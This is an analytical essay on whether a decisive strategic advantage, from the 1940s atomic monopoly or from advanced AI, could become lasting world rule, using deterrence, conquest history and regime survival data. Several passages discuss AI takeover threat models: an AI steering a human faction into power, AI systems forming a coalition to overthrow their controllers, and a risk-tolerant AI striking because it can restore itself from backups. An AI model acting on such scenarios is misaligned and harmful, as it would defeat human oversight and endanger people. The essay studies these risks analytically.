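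The political scientist George Quester argued in *Nuclear Monopoly* that the people most afraid of the Soviet Union were often the least eager to attack early, according to a post in the alternative-history forum thread *USA Declares Nuclear Monopoly After WWII*. Around 1948, they thought Stalin might start a war despite the American monopoly, because he expected his larger army to win even if he lost a city or two, so they wanted a much bigger arsenal before the United States threatened anyone. On this account, the strongest supporters of confrontation did not yet believe the advantage was decisive.

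The other route was to trade the monopoly for a strong international authority. Restricted Data's *Liminal 1946* (2013), by the historian Alex Wellerstein, describes an American plan from early 1946 that relied on physical control of nuclear materials instead of secrecy. President Truman and his more hawkish advisers, including Secretary of State James Byrnes, disliked it, but somebody leaked it, the State Department published it, and people took it to be American policy. While Washington was preparing to share control of the bomb, a Senate committee was adding a strict secrecy clause to a bill on atomic energy.

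The United States presented its formal proposal, the Baruch Plan, to the United Nations that June. An international agency would have taken control of uranium and thorium mining and of nuclear technology, and the United States would have given up its monopoly. The permanent members of the Security Council would also have given up their vetoes on nuclear matters, so that a great power caught breaking the rules could not block its own punishment. Stalin saw that the American side could easily outvote the Soviet Union and its allies, and rejected the plan.

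Bostrom says that a strong version of this approach, in which a United Nations without vetoes held a nuclear monopoly, might have had a chance of working. It might have solved one global coordination problem, the nuclear arms race. But countries would still have set their own taxes and run their own armies, so it would have been much weaker than the most powerful singletons he describes. It also depended on the agreement of the state over which the United States had its advantage. The American monopoly may have provided little bargaining power, because governments that did not expect a war-weary United States to use the bomb had little reason to make concessions in return for its removal.

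The window closed because the Soviet Union, helped by its spies, built a bomb, and the United States neither stopped it nor made a deal. American planners couldn't tell how much time they had. They once estimated that Russia was unlikely to have atomic weapons in quantity for eight to fifteen years. Some senior American officials refused to believe the Soviets had tested a bomb even after American and British weather aircraft collected radioactive samples on paper filters, according to the Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*. The article argues that a lead in AI would be even harder to measure, because no such physical trace would show when a rival had reached superintelligence.

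### Was the monopoly a decisive advantage?

By Bostrom's definition, the United States had a decisive strategic advantage if it could have achieved complete world domination. *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort* (Harmon, Rice and colleagues, 1949), a secret report by two officers each from the Army, Navy and Air Force, examined part of this question shortly before the American atomic monopoly ended. It assessed a plan to attack 70 Soviet urban areas over about 30 days, mainly with atomic bombs, if Soviet aggression started a war. At the end of 1948, the United States had fewer bombs than the plan had targets.

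Even assuming that every bomb would reach its target, the committee expected Soviet industrial capacity to fall by only 30 to 40 percent, and not permanently. The attacks would kill up to 2.7 million people and injure another 4 million, but they would not "bring about capitulation" by themselves or seriously weaken the leadership's control over the population. Most Soviet citizens would probably become more willing to fight. The army could still advance rapidly into parts of Western Europe, the Middle East and the Far East, but it would then weaken as fuel ran short.

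This counts heavily against the United States having had a DSA with the weapons it possessed. The committee's most optimistic assumption was also doubtful, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff were separately examining how many bombers would get through. Commenters in *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, a discussion on LessWrong, point out that American bombers were slow, that Soviet jet fighters were improving, and that the Soviet nuclear programme was spread over secret sites that the United States might not have found. An air force that used all its bombs at once would also have had none left to threaten anyone with.

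Harmon and colleagues, however, assessed only the first phase of a longer war, and wrote that further attacks could increase the damage. The Joint Chiefs expected the Soviet oil industry to suffer considerably more than industry as a whole. The Soviet Union had no atomic bombs of its own, and the committee thought that the advantages of using the American ones early "would be transcending". The United States might also have had a much larger arsenal if it had made an all-out effort from 1945, as in Bostrom's violent scenario. A long war might then have ended in Soviet defeat, at an appalling cost.

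This second argument relies on the phrase "in a position to achieve". A government that could build a decisive arsenal in three years could obtain a DSA but does not yet have one, since its rivals can use the same three years. If being able to build the arsenal were enough, the United States would have had a DSA before it had a single bomb. So it probably didn't have a DSA on Bostrom's definition in 1946 or 1947. It may have been approaching one by 1949, and the Soviet test did not immediately change that. A participant in the LessWrong discussion contrasted this with AI, because people can copy software almost instantly, while bombs take years to make in quantity. An AI project might therefore get from an invention to a decisive number of copies much more quickly.

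To keep its monopoly after a successful war, the United States would also have had to prevent every other country from building the bomb. In Bostrom's list of dates, Britain had one by 1952, France by 1960 and China by 1964. The United States would have had to stop two allies as well as its enemies, by threats or by force, for as long as it wanted the monopoly to last. Defeating the Soviet Union might have been enough for domination in 1950, but not to still hold that position in 1964.

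The case is much easier on Takahashi's definition, because the United States lacked an effective countermeasure to its opponent's most obvious move. The Soviet army could have invaded Western Europe, and the planned bombing would not have stopped its early advance. This also bears on the test in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* that a DSA must remove an opponent's will or ability to retaliate, or make the retaliation harmless. Although the Soviet Union couldn't retaliate against American cities with atomic weapons in 1949, it could still use tanks against America's allies.

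The essay's main definition gives a less stable answer, because it depends on political will. In peacetime, hardly any American leader was willing to kill millions of people to stop a research programme, so by this definition the United States did not have a DSA, even if its bombers could have done the job. But the same leaders had a plan to bomb 70 Soviet urban areas if Stalin invaded West Germany. An invasion could have created the necessary will overnight, with the same arsenal, although the United States would still have needed the ability to find and destroy the Soviet programme. One participant in the LessWrong discussion concluded more generally that what counts as a DSA depends on the holder's values. This seems true of the essay's definition, but under Bostrom's a government can have a DSA that its values would stop it from using.

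According to the essay, an enforceable treaty can also give a DSA to the countries that lead it. If Stalin had accepted the Baruch Plan, the states with a majority in the new agency might have gained a DSA together in 1946, when the American arsenal was too small to provide one on its own.

Under the EA Forum's current definition, it matters whether the United States could have made its dominance safe from future attacks as well as those possible at the time. It would have needed inspectors in every country, or occupation forces, after 1949 as much as before. The Baruch Plan came closest to providing this, but Stalin could refuse it, and no American government was prepared to impose such a system by force.

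## The argument from an advantage to permanent rule

Since a DSA is only an ability, it takes a further argument to get from a DSA to lasting rule. Few authors write this argument out. It needs at least five premises about whoever has the DSA, the holder:

1. The holder uses the advantage to try to take control of the world.
2. The attempt succeeds against every rival, including states with nuclear weapons.
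3. Afterwards, no outside rival can rebuild, steal or copy the technology behind the advantage.
4. The holder's own side does not split.
5. Nothing later undoes the result.

If all five premises are true, the holder rules permanently, but if only the first four are, it rules until something else ends its rule. In Arden, premises 1 and 2 were true, and premise 4 became false in year 12.

Public discussion tends to skip most of these steps, including premise 2. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, observe that people often expect the winner of the AGI race to "rule the world" but rarely mention nuclear deterrence.

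Mateusz divides the case for an American AI race into four claims: that AI could give a superpower a decisive strategic advantage (DSA), that an American DSA would be good, that the United States could get one soon enough to justify the investment, and that racing gives it the best chance of making its values dominate the future, even if rivals respond. This is more careful than most treatments, and Mateusz doubts the third claim. But the list moves from getting a DSA to dominating the future without a separate claim about keeping power.

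Other texts give arguments for particular premises. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, a student dissertation, sets out Bostrom's reasons for expecting a superintelligence to use its lead, disable its competitors and avoid betrayal by its own parts. Leopold Aschenbrenner has argued for premise 2.

### Would the holder use it?

Bostrom points out that people might hold back because they dislike large gambles, follow moral rules or fear their fellow conspirators. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace gave uncertainty as a further reason in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. Lalwani imagined somebody telling the president that an AI system had located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. The president might not believe it, and even if he did, he might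 not be sure enough to attack. Winter-Levy said that leaders know what a nuclear war looks like, but have much less idea how bad it would be to live in a world where a rival had won the AI race.

This objection is strongest for a democratic government, since an authoritarian one would have fewer qualms about striking. A commenter on *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, a post on AI and nuclear deterrence, pointed out that an AI might accept the destruction of 99 percent of its own side if the enemy lost everything, because it could restore its lost copies from backups. The poster agreed that agents who tolerate risk, rebuild easily or care mainly about the distant future would strike with a much smaller lead.

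More than one actor might also gain such an advantage. If three successive holders each had a one-in-five chance of acting on it, the chance that at least one would is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49 percent. So premise 1 could be likely even if most holders are cautious.

It's less clear what counts as trying to take control. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, thinks a project with a well-behaved AI might use its lead to help the United Nations ban unauthorised AGI projects. This would stop the project's rivals but leave existing governments in charge of almost everything else.

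### Can anyone disarm a nuclear state?

Definitions of a DSA differ on whether its holder could try to take over the world and fail. Kokotajlo's own *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021) allows that somebody with a DSA might "try and fail due to bad luck". The policy researcher Pimpale, in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, instead defines a DSA as the ability to disable all other states' nuclear arsenals at once without suffering unacceptable damage. This definition already includes most of premise 2, so anyone who doubts that a state could disarm its rivals must also doubt that it could get a DSA. Winter-Levy complained that the concept "conflates a lot of different things in one phrase".

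Nuclear deterrence depends on a secure second strike, the ability to retaliate after absorbing an attack. Lalwani described three ways to defeat it. An attacker could destroy the whole arsenal in what strategists call a splendid first strike, disable the networks that carry launch orders, or build missile defences that stop the retaliation.

All three are very hard. Submarines hide in tens of millions of square miles of ocean, and seawater blocks radar almost completely. Russia and China also keep missiles on trucks that can hide in tunnels or under netting. Some command bunkers are about 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct hit. Even if an attacker destroyed the British government, submarine commanders would open a letter from the prime minister that might order them to retaliate. Missile defences would have less than 30 minutes to track and hit warheads travelling at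 about 20 times the speed of sound among decoys that cost much less than interceptors.

An attacker also has to do nearly all of this at the same moment, without having tested the plan on the real targets. Suppose a rival has 12 submarines at sea and the attacker has a 95 percent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The attacker's chance of destroying all 12 is 0.95¹², or about 54 percent. At 99 percent per submarine it is about 89 percent, so roughly one attempt in nine would leave at least one submarine able to fire. According to Winter-Levy, a single submarine can carry up to 200 warheads.

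The numbers in this example are invented, and the chances may not be independent, since a detection method that finds one submarine may find them all. But for the same reason, a single hidden flaw in the method could make it miss the whole fleet. The defenders can try to create such flaws, for example by playing recordings of submarines into the water. They can also build decoy trucks, cover roads with netting or drive their launchers faster. None of this requires AI as good as the attacker's.

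Not everyone thinks an attacker needs near-certainty. The US government has long held that limiting the damage is worthwhile, since losing two cities is very different from losing 20. Many academics instead consider it pointless to destroy 90 percent of an arsenal, because the remaining 10 percent would still devastate the attacker. Rodriguez, who conducted the interview, mentions a first strike that is 95 percent effective in a summary of it. China has about 600 warheads, according to *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, so such a strike would leave about 30. A very risk-tolerant AI might accept that, though an American president probably would not.

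The best reply on behalf of premise 2 concerns cost. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, lists six things an attacker must do:

- prevent the rival from launching as soon as it detects the attack
- find and destroy its submarines
- find and destroy its mobile launchers
- destroy its missile silos
- intercept whatever survives
- overcome the taboo against using nuclear weapons

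Pimpale argues that these tasks have always been physically possible but too expensive. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defender can't keep up. If AI did most of the engineering and paperwork and cut the interceptor's cost to $100,000, the leading country could outbuild its rival.

By the mid-2030s, he thinks, a country with a large AI lead might be able to afford satellites that detect submarines by their wakes, underwater drones that follow them, and tens of thousands of interceptors in space. More precise missiles could also carry much smaller warheads. He estimates that a strike might then kill tens of thousands of people rather than the tens of millions expected in the past, which would make leaders more willing to order one. So the same improvement could make both premises 1 and 2 more likely.

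Pimpale gives a good answer to the objection that a disarming strike would cost too much, but a weaker one to the objection that nobody could be sure it would work. Cheap satellites would provide more data and more backups, but the attacker still couldn't rehearse the strike. Rivals would also see the satellites and interceptors going up and could respond during construction. Winter-Levy was more concerned about an AI that suddenly got much better at analysing intelligence a government already collects, because rivals might not notice. Whether a dangerous window opens depends on whether AI improves faster than the threatened states can adapt. Lalwani said a very fast takeoff could really change the calculation.

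The threatened states could also adapt in ways that make victory less attractive. Goldstein and Salib report Aschenbrenner's argument that superintelligent AI could find an enemy's nuclear weapons with sensors and disable them with billions of tiny drones. They reply that governments fearing this could let more people order a launch, or set their weapons to fire automatically unless somebody regularly stopped them. A desperate state could threaten to set off a hidden stockpile on its own territory and cause a nuclear winter, which would make missile defence irrelevant. These measures would greatly increase the risk of accidental war, but they might deter an attacker.

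A holder might instead avoid a single decisive attack. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* describes a leader that makes a series of small demands, none worth a nuclear war, or outgrows its rivals until their governments collapse. The post expresses doubt that the United States could overcome China's deterrent, because China has its own AI industry and could keep improving its defences. Russia might lose its influence as its economy became obsolete, and smaller nuclear states would be even easier to disarm or pressure. This ranking seems plausible, but premise 2 requires success against every rival, so it is false if even one state remains secure. The slow route also takes years, during which the leader must stay ahead.

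### Could outsiders rebuild the technology?

Once the holder has taken over, everyone else has a strong motive to get what it has. Paul Christiano, who doubted that a small group could get this far, argued in KatjaGrace's reading group that even in a war, when people have reason to keep inventions secret, allies share technology until at most a handful of factions remain. He added that the 10,000-fold rise in productivity in his estimate would give a billion-dollar project about $10 trillion of output, still a modest share of the total. With a thousandfold rise, the project would still be smaller than the world's militaries.

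Christiano allowed for one exception. A resource that had seemed unimportant, such as the capacity to do AI research, might suddenly become the most important one in the world. A company's share of the world's resources could then jump from 0.01 percent to 90 percent. If the change were slow, others would see it coming and invest too.

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) challenged the view that gradual progress rules out a DSA. He accepted for the sake of argument that AI would bring something like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster, and estimated at least a 30 percent chance that one project could still get a DSA.

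He begins with the historical claim that, several times in the last 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the world as it had been 30 years earlier. Iron-hulled steamships, for example, made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. If progress were 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of about four months to three years would give the same advantage as a 30-year lead.

He then argues that a project could get this far ahead without inventing more than the rest of the world combined. Everyone can use published ideas, but only the leader can also use the ones it keeps secret. Leaks would speed up less than research, because spies and institutions would still be human. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build a bomb. Investors might also fund a project for several years before it made a profit.

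One objection is that the other countries or companies could share their research and cut off the leader. Kokotajlo replied that AI progress depends on a few talented people talking face to face, so a research coalition would be harder to organise than a trade embargo. He also said that a coalition that did succeed could be considered a project with a DSA. His claim about DSAs would then still hold, but a broad coalition of governments would be much less likely to seize power as one actor, and would have more ways to split afterwards.

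Kokotajlo himself later found a bigger problem, writing in his review that he had confused a lead measured in secret ideas with a lead measured in time. Suppose the world discovers 10 important ideas a year and the leading project has 30 secret ones, which puts it three years ahead. If research everywhere becomes ten times faster, the world discovers 100 ideas a year and the same secrets give a lead of less than four months. Kokotajlo estimates that the leader needs a three-year lead at that speed, or 300 secret ideas. It has to increase its number of secret ideas tenfold, while public research helps its competitors just as much as it helps the leader.

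Kokotajlo concluded that his original argument was wrong, but he still thought a decisive strategic advantage was possible. He thought a single company could probably gain one if it did 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. According to the review, Christiano also agreed that a major power could pull ahead and win a war easily, and was sceptical mainly about smaller entities such as companies. A commenter argued that secrets would become easier to keep because spying depends partly on social processes that AI won't accelerate as much as research. Kokotajlo agreed that this would matter, but wasn't sure it would be enough.

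These arguments are about the period before a takeover. They are weaker evidence about premise 3, because a world ruler could confiscate computers and ban research, which a company can't do. A participant in the 2014 reading group doubted that this would be enough, since a small hidden AI could survive for thousands of years and might be very hard to find. Another replied that the ruler would only need to keep other AIs from becoming too powerful, not eliminate them, and that this would be easier if it controlled most of the computers they ran on.

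*Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* points out that a competitor only needs technology that can block domination, which usually takes less time to develop than the ability to dominate. A ruler would therefore have to watch for such technology as well as for rival superintelligences. That seems feasible for a ruler with reliable inspectors everywhere, so much of the case for premise 3 depends on premise 4.

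### Would the winning side stay together?

The main argument for premise 4 is Bostrom's point that a single AI's parts need not have goals of their own. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* accepts this and infers that betrayal would never happen. That conclusion is too strong, because it assumes that every copy keeps the same goals after years of learning different things and doing different jobs. Bostrom's point is still a good reason to expect an AI to have less trouble with loyalty than a government does.

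A government or company that holds a decisive strategic advantage has to trust both its people and its AI. In the reading group, Grace noted that even if the United States could have dominated the world with the atomic bomb, it would have been hard for any small group of Americans to do so. Another participant added that it would have been very hard for such a group "to KEEP domination".

In the comments on his review, Kokotajlo describes powerful AI systems forming a coalition and overthrowing the people in charge. A holder of a decisive strategic advantage that relied on such systems could be overthrown by them. He also expects that a company might take power by gaining control of the US government through lobbying, activism and some "skullduggery", rather than by fighting it. If a company can capture a government from inside, another faction could later capture the company in the same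 way.

Replacing generals and police officers with AI would help only if the AI really was obedient, and a large lead over other countries doesn't guarantee that.

### Why one large lead might be enough

The objections to each premise make the argument look weak. Suppose premise 1 has a 0.5 chance of being true, and premises 2, 3 and 4 have chances of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5, each assuming the earlier premises are true. The chance that all four are true is then 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.075.

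The strongest reason to treat taking power and keeping it as one step is that a very large lead might make all four premises true. A superintelligence far beyond anything its rivals had could be confident enough to act and capable enough to disarm them, detect secret laboratories and hold its own side together. If such a lead raises the probability of each premise to 0.9, the product is about 0.66.

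| Illustrative case | 1. Holder acts | 2. Attempt succeeds | 3. No outsider rebuilds | 4. No split | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate lead | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.075 |
| Very large lead | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.66 |
| Very large lead that doesn't help with loyalty | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.36 |

These numbers are invented, but they illustrate a mistake that critics can make. Suppose we think there is a 30 percent chance of the very large lead in the second row and a 70 percent chance of the moderate one. The chance that all four premises are true is then 0.3 × 0.66 + 0.7 × 0.075, or about 0.25. Averaging the chances for each premise and then multiplying the averages gives only about 0.16, because this leaves out the tendency of the premises to be true together.

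A successful takeover would also be evidence that the lead was very large. With the numbers above, the holder acts and succeeds 81 percent of the time if its lead is very large, but only 30 percent of the time if it is moderate. If we learned that a takeover had succeeded, the chance that the lead was very large would rise from 30 to about 54 percent. The chance that premises 3 and 4 were also true would be about 55 percent, compared with 42 percent if we ignored this evidence. People who expect whoever takes over the world to keep it may be reasoning partly in this way, and that part of their reasoning is correct.

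Even the optimistic row leaves about a one-in-three chance that at least one of the four premises is false. For all four to be true with a probability of 0.95, each would need a probability of almost 0.99. None of the rows includes premise 5, and if its probability were 0.5, the optimistic row's 0.66 would fall to 0.33.

The third row matters most for human holders. Like Arden's officers, the holder's own people and AI systems also have the technology, so they may become more dangerous as it improves. A larger lead could therefore make premise 4 less likely, unless part of the lead is a better method of making AI obedient. The second row is more plausible for a single AI whose parts share its goals. So the case for merging the steps depends heavily on who takes over.

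### Mexico and Peru

The Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires are a smaller-scale test of these premises. Cortés set out for Mexico in 1519 with six hundred men, sixteen horses and ten cannon, according to Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest in the New World*. In Peru, Pizarro's men invited the Inca ruler Atahualpa to a meeting, ambushed and captured him, took an enormous ransom in gold and executed him, according to another Macmillan textbook.

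Kokotajlo uses these cases to argue that an AI could take over the world without being stronger than everyone else combined. He thinks the Spaniards' technological lead was modest, and that their experience of conquest and skilful diplomacy made up the difference. When members of the reading group objected that local rebels had done much of the fighting, he replied that an AI would have human allies too. A takeover might look like a world war between human factions, with an AI advising one of them and somehow ending up in charge.

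Others give disease a much larger role. Macmillan's *Spaniards Conquer Indian Empires* says that smallpox killed thousands in the Aztec capital in 1521 and helped Cortés take it as much as military resources and strategy did. In Peru, smallpox probably struck before Pizarro arrived, and Atahualpa had just fought a civil war against his brother. Kokotajlo at first conceded that his lesson might apply only in times of chaos, but withdrew the concession after reading three long histories of the conquests. He also cites the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque, who captured key ports around the Indian Ocean without help from epidemics. Disease makes Mexico and Peru weaker evidence that a small technological lead is enough, but they still show that a small force can exploit a crisis it didn't plan.

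Premises 1 and 2 were true in both cases, and premise 3 was mostly true. The Incas learned to use captured horses and weapons and kept an independent state in the mountains until 1572, but they never recovered their empire. Other European countries already had the same technology as Spain, so Spain couldn't stop them from taking territory elsewhere in the Americas, but it kept Mexico and Peru.

Premise 4 failed almost immediately. Pizarro's partner Diego de Almagro fought him for control of Cuzco, Pizarro's side executed Almagro in 1538, and Almagro's supporters murdered Pizarro in 1541. Pizarro's brother Gonzalo then rebelled against the Spanish crown, and his army killed the king's viceroy. In Mexico, Cortés became so rich and popular that the crown curtailed his power, according to Christianity Today's *Hernando Cortés*.

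The conquistadors lost most of their power within a generation, while Spain ruled for about three centuries, so whether the winners kept power depends on who counts as the winner. Spain survived the fighting in Peru partly because it could send new officials from across the ocean and pardon rebels who changed sides. A world government would have no unaffected home country to send help, but it would also have no foreign enemies to exploit its quarrels.

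Disease may have helped Spain keep power as well as take it, because epidemics continued for decades and greatly reduced the number of people who could have rebelled. But it did nothing to keep the Spanish settlers loyal. Napoleon invaded Spain in 1808 and threw its government into crisis, and wars of independence followed. Spanish rule ended in Mexico in 1821 and in Peru soon afterwards. Many rebel leaders were descendants of Spanish settlers, and they had the horses, steel and guns that Atahualpa's army had lacked.

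## What would make world dominance last

Spain ruled Mexico for three centuries, which is a long time but not permanent. The hazard rate makes the difference exact. It is the chance that a ruling order ends in a given year, if it has lasted until then. An order that lasts T years has survived every one of them, so its chance of lasting that long is the product

S(T) = (1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − h_T),

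where h₁ is the hazard in year 1, h₂ the hazard in year 2, and so on.

Every year with any hazard makes this product smaller, so it may seem that every order must end eventually. But a number can keep shrinking without ever approaching zero. For a small hazard h, 1 − h is very close to e^(−h), so S(T) is close to e raised to minus the sum of the hazards. If the yearly hazards add up to a finite sum, the chance of survival levels off above zero. If the sum grows without limit, the chance falls towards zero. (This assumes that no single year brings certain collapse.)

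| Chance of lasting | Hazard of 1% every year | Hazard of 5%, shrinking by a tenth each year | Hazard of 5% divided by the year number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 90% | 72% | 86% |
| 100 years | 37% | 60% | 77% |
| 1,000 years | 0.004% | 60% | 69% |
| 1 million years | Practically 0 | 60% | 49% |
| Forever | 0 | 60% | 0 |

A constant hazard of 1 percent a year adds 0.01 to the sum every year, so the sum eventually passes any limit. If the hazard starts at 5 percent and shrinks by a tenth each year (5 percent, then 4.5, then 4.05), the sum reaches about 0.33 after 10 years and approaches 0.5 but never passes it. If the hazard is 5 percent divided by the year number (5 percent, then 2.5, then 1.7), the sum still grows without limit, but so slowly that the chance of survival halves only each time the order becomes about a million times older.

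Only the order whose hazard shrinks by a tenth each year can be permanent, and even that order has a 40 percent chance of ending, almost all of it in the first few decades. Observers could not tell from its age that it might be permanent, because for roughly the first 13,500 years, the order whose hazard is divided by the year number is more likely to be still standing.

A million years is close enough to forever for most purposes, and some writers use a shorter standard. *Lock-in* usually means that some feature of the world has become very hard to change. *Here Are The Pathways*, a LessWrong post on the subject, uses the term for anything that stays stable for centuries, millennia or longer. An order with the same risk of ending every year would have an even chance of lasting 1,000 years if that risk were about one in 1,400. For a million years, the risk would have to be about one in 1.4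 million.

### How long regimes have lasted

*Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution* (Djuve, Knutsen and Wig, 2018) dates more than 1,900 regimes in 197 states, colonies and other territories from 1789 to 2016. It defines a regime as the formal and informal rules essential for choosing leaders and keeping them in power. From 1880 to the First World War, between 1 and 5 percent of regimes broke down each year. About 20 percent did in 1848, when revolutions spread across Europe, and the rate was almost as high in the years just after each world war. Even at a steady 5 percent a year, only about one regime in 170 would last a century.

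These figures cover regimes of every origin, including democracies. How long authoritarian governments last depends a great deal on how they came to power. Non-revolutionary ones, including those that began with a military coup, last 15 years on average, according to The World's *Revolutions and lasting change* (2020). Those that came out of a violent social revolution average nearly 40 years. If the risk of losing power were constant, these averages would correspond to a risk of about 6.7 and 2.5 percent a year, and to a 0.1 and 8 percent chance of lasting a century. Some revolutionary governments, such as China's, are still in power, so the final average for this group will be higher.

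The figures come from *Social Revolution and Authoritarian Durability* (Lachapelle, Levitsky and colleagues, 2020), which attributes the difference to the dangerous early years, when revolutionary governments often have to fight for survival. Those that win come out with a united leadership, loyal security forces and few organised rivals. On this account, how long a regime lasts depends more on how it consolidates power than on how it seizes it. Someone who took over the world with an overwhelming technological lead might win so easily that their followers never went through such a struggle. But the early years also destroy some revolutionary governments, such as Hungary's in 1919, which lasted about four months.

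Regimes last longer than individual rulers. *Power Acquisition and Leadership Survival* compares leaders who took office through a coup with leaders who staged an "autocoup", illegally extending their power while already in office. Autocoup leaders stayed in power for about 10.8 years afterwards on average, longer than coup leaders. Among 374 leaders who lost power irregularly, 246 fell to a coup, so the people best placed to remove a ruler were usually insiders.

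But a regime often survives its leader. Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014) found that only about 45 percent of leadership changes in autocracies since the Second World War led to a change of regime. When an autocracy broke down, another autocracy replaced it more than half the time. The hazard therefore depends on whether the ruler, the ruler's system, or autocracy in general has to last.

How long a regime lasts also depends on how its end is defined. Geddes and her colleagues treat Iran from 1925 to the Shah's flight in 1979 as one regime. Djuve and colleagues end one regime with the Anglo-Soviet invasion of 1941 and another with the coup of 1953, because each changed how Iran chose its rulers. For the same countries and years, they count 925 regimes, while Geddes's group counts 487. A "permanent" world order would raise the same difficulty, since its institutions could keep their names while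 the real rules changed.

### Goals, guards and backups

All of these regimes had foreign neighbours, human soldiers and rulers who would die. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023), in *AGI and Lock-in*, ask how long an institution could last without these weaknesses. They consider an institution that has uncontested military and economic dominance, at least for a time. They assume AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human, but not superintelligence. They conclude that such an institution could pursue a wide variety of goals for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

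"AGI and Lock-in" assumes that an institution has become dominant and argues that its dominance could last, whereas takeover stories usually argue that someone could seize power and assume that they would keep it. An institution could become dominant by seizing power, but the paper's main example is one that most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set up. The paper claims only that such stability is feasible, not that anybody will choose it.

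Under their definition, a feature of the long-run future is locked in at some time if it was notably uncertain before then and much less uncertain afterwards. This doesn't require a ruler either, so human extinction would be a lock-in.

The institution would first need an exact record of its goals. A written text doesn't preserve the judgement behind it, and nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a moral dilemma created by a new technology. An AI could instead spend a long time learning what the founders meant, including how their goals apply in unusual cases, and the institution could store that AI. If scientists learn to emulate human brains on computers, it could store emulations of the founders. Whenever a new question came up, the institution could start a fresh copy of the AI or the emulations and ask.

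Digital error correction would protect these records from decay. Suppose the institution keeps nine copies and once a year replaces any that differ from the majority. If each copy has a 1 percent chance of being corrupted by accident each year, independently of the others, the chance that five or more are corrupted in the same year is about one in 80 million. Over a million years, the chance of this happening would be about 1 percent, and a few more copies would make it negligible. A single accident could corrupt every copy in a building, so the institution would spread its copies around the world. Then only a worldwide disaster or a deliberate attack could destroy them all.

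Natural disasters are a more serious problem on this timescale. Finnveden and colleagues cite an estimate that natural events have about a one in 10,000 chance per century of causing an existential catastrophe for humanity. At that rate, humanity would have only a 37 percent chance of getting through a million years, or 10,000 centuries, without one. To last millions of years, an institution would have to be much hardier than humanity.

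An institution run by AI systems seems able to survive natural disasters. Large asteroids and volcanic eruptions threaten the whole world mainly because dust blocks the sun for years, which kills plants and the animals that eat them. AI systems could run on nuclear power or stored energy until the dust clears, and they don't catch diseases. The expanding sun will make the Earth uninhabitable in a billion years or more, but by then the institution could have spread to other planets.

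A dominant institution would find it harder to guarantee the loyalty of its AI systems than to store information. Nobody yet knows how to align advanced AI reliably, but Finnveden and colleagues argue that such an institution would face an easier version of the problem than today's developers do. It would need only human-level systems, and it could use slow and expensive methods because it could stop anyone else from deploying unsafe systems that worked better. The AI's values would only need to be close enough to the founders' values that the founders preferred relying on the AI to handing power to generations of human successors.

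Even loyal systems have to learn about a changing world, and learning could change their values, as it does in humans. The institution could take several precautions:

- It could frequently reset AI systems to a state that it had already tested thoroughly.
- Systems that had learned little since their last reset could supervise those that had learned a lot.
- Before an important decision, it could start several original copies, brief each one differently and compare their answers.
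- If a certain argument or discovery kept changing the systems' values, it could keep them away from it, or even halt progress in philosophy and technology.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests a simple version of the reset, in which a regime saves a snapshot of a perfectly loyal model and keeps replacing its AI workforce with fresh copies.

Finally, the institution would have to prevent anyone else from becoming strong enough to overthrow it. Finnveden and colleagues think it could assign one loyal AI to watch each person. They estimate that hardware that probably matches or exceeds a human brain's computing power rented for about $10 an hour in 2022. At that price, watching eight billion people around the clock would have cost about $700 trillion a year, several times world economic output. But they report that the price of computation has historically fallen between 6-fold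 and 300-fold per decade. A decade at the fastest rate would cut the annual cost to about $2.3 trillion, and a decade at the slowest to about $117 trillion.

They doubt that so much surveillance would be necessary. The institution would mainly need to stop people from building very destructive weapons or leaving for parts of space that it didn't control. They are most uncertain about cybersecurity, because a single hack might do worldwide damage in a very centralised world.

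### Why past regimes fell

Finnveden and colleagues also discuss four reasons why past governments have been unstable. They argue that each could disappear, and that past instability is therefore not strong evidence about the future.

The most obvious threat to a lasting regime is **foreign intervention**. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years because Germany lost a war. Outsiders can also weaken a regime without attacking it. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in their system because people in freer countries were obviously richer and happier. This threat is the easiest to rule out because, as with Bostrom's bad singleton, nobody would be left outside a world government.

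Regimes also change because of **ageing and death**. When a leader dies, the successor may want something different, and Caplan considers succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. Medicine might eliminate ageing in humans, and AI rulers wouldn't age. But an analysis by Anders Sandberg, a researcher on the long-term future, suggests that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer without ageing. Caplan and Sandberg can both be right, because most dictators may lose power before old age matters, while a stable regime such as the Soviet one lasts long enough for succession to become its main source of change.

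**Technological and social change** can favour new values. Agriculture allowed larger groups to live together, which favoured hierarchy, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread. Such changes would stop at technological maturity, when people have invented all major technologies. They might matter much less even before then, because a powerless group could overtake an institution with vast numbers of loyal AI systems only if a new technology gave the group an enormous advantage.

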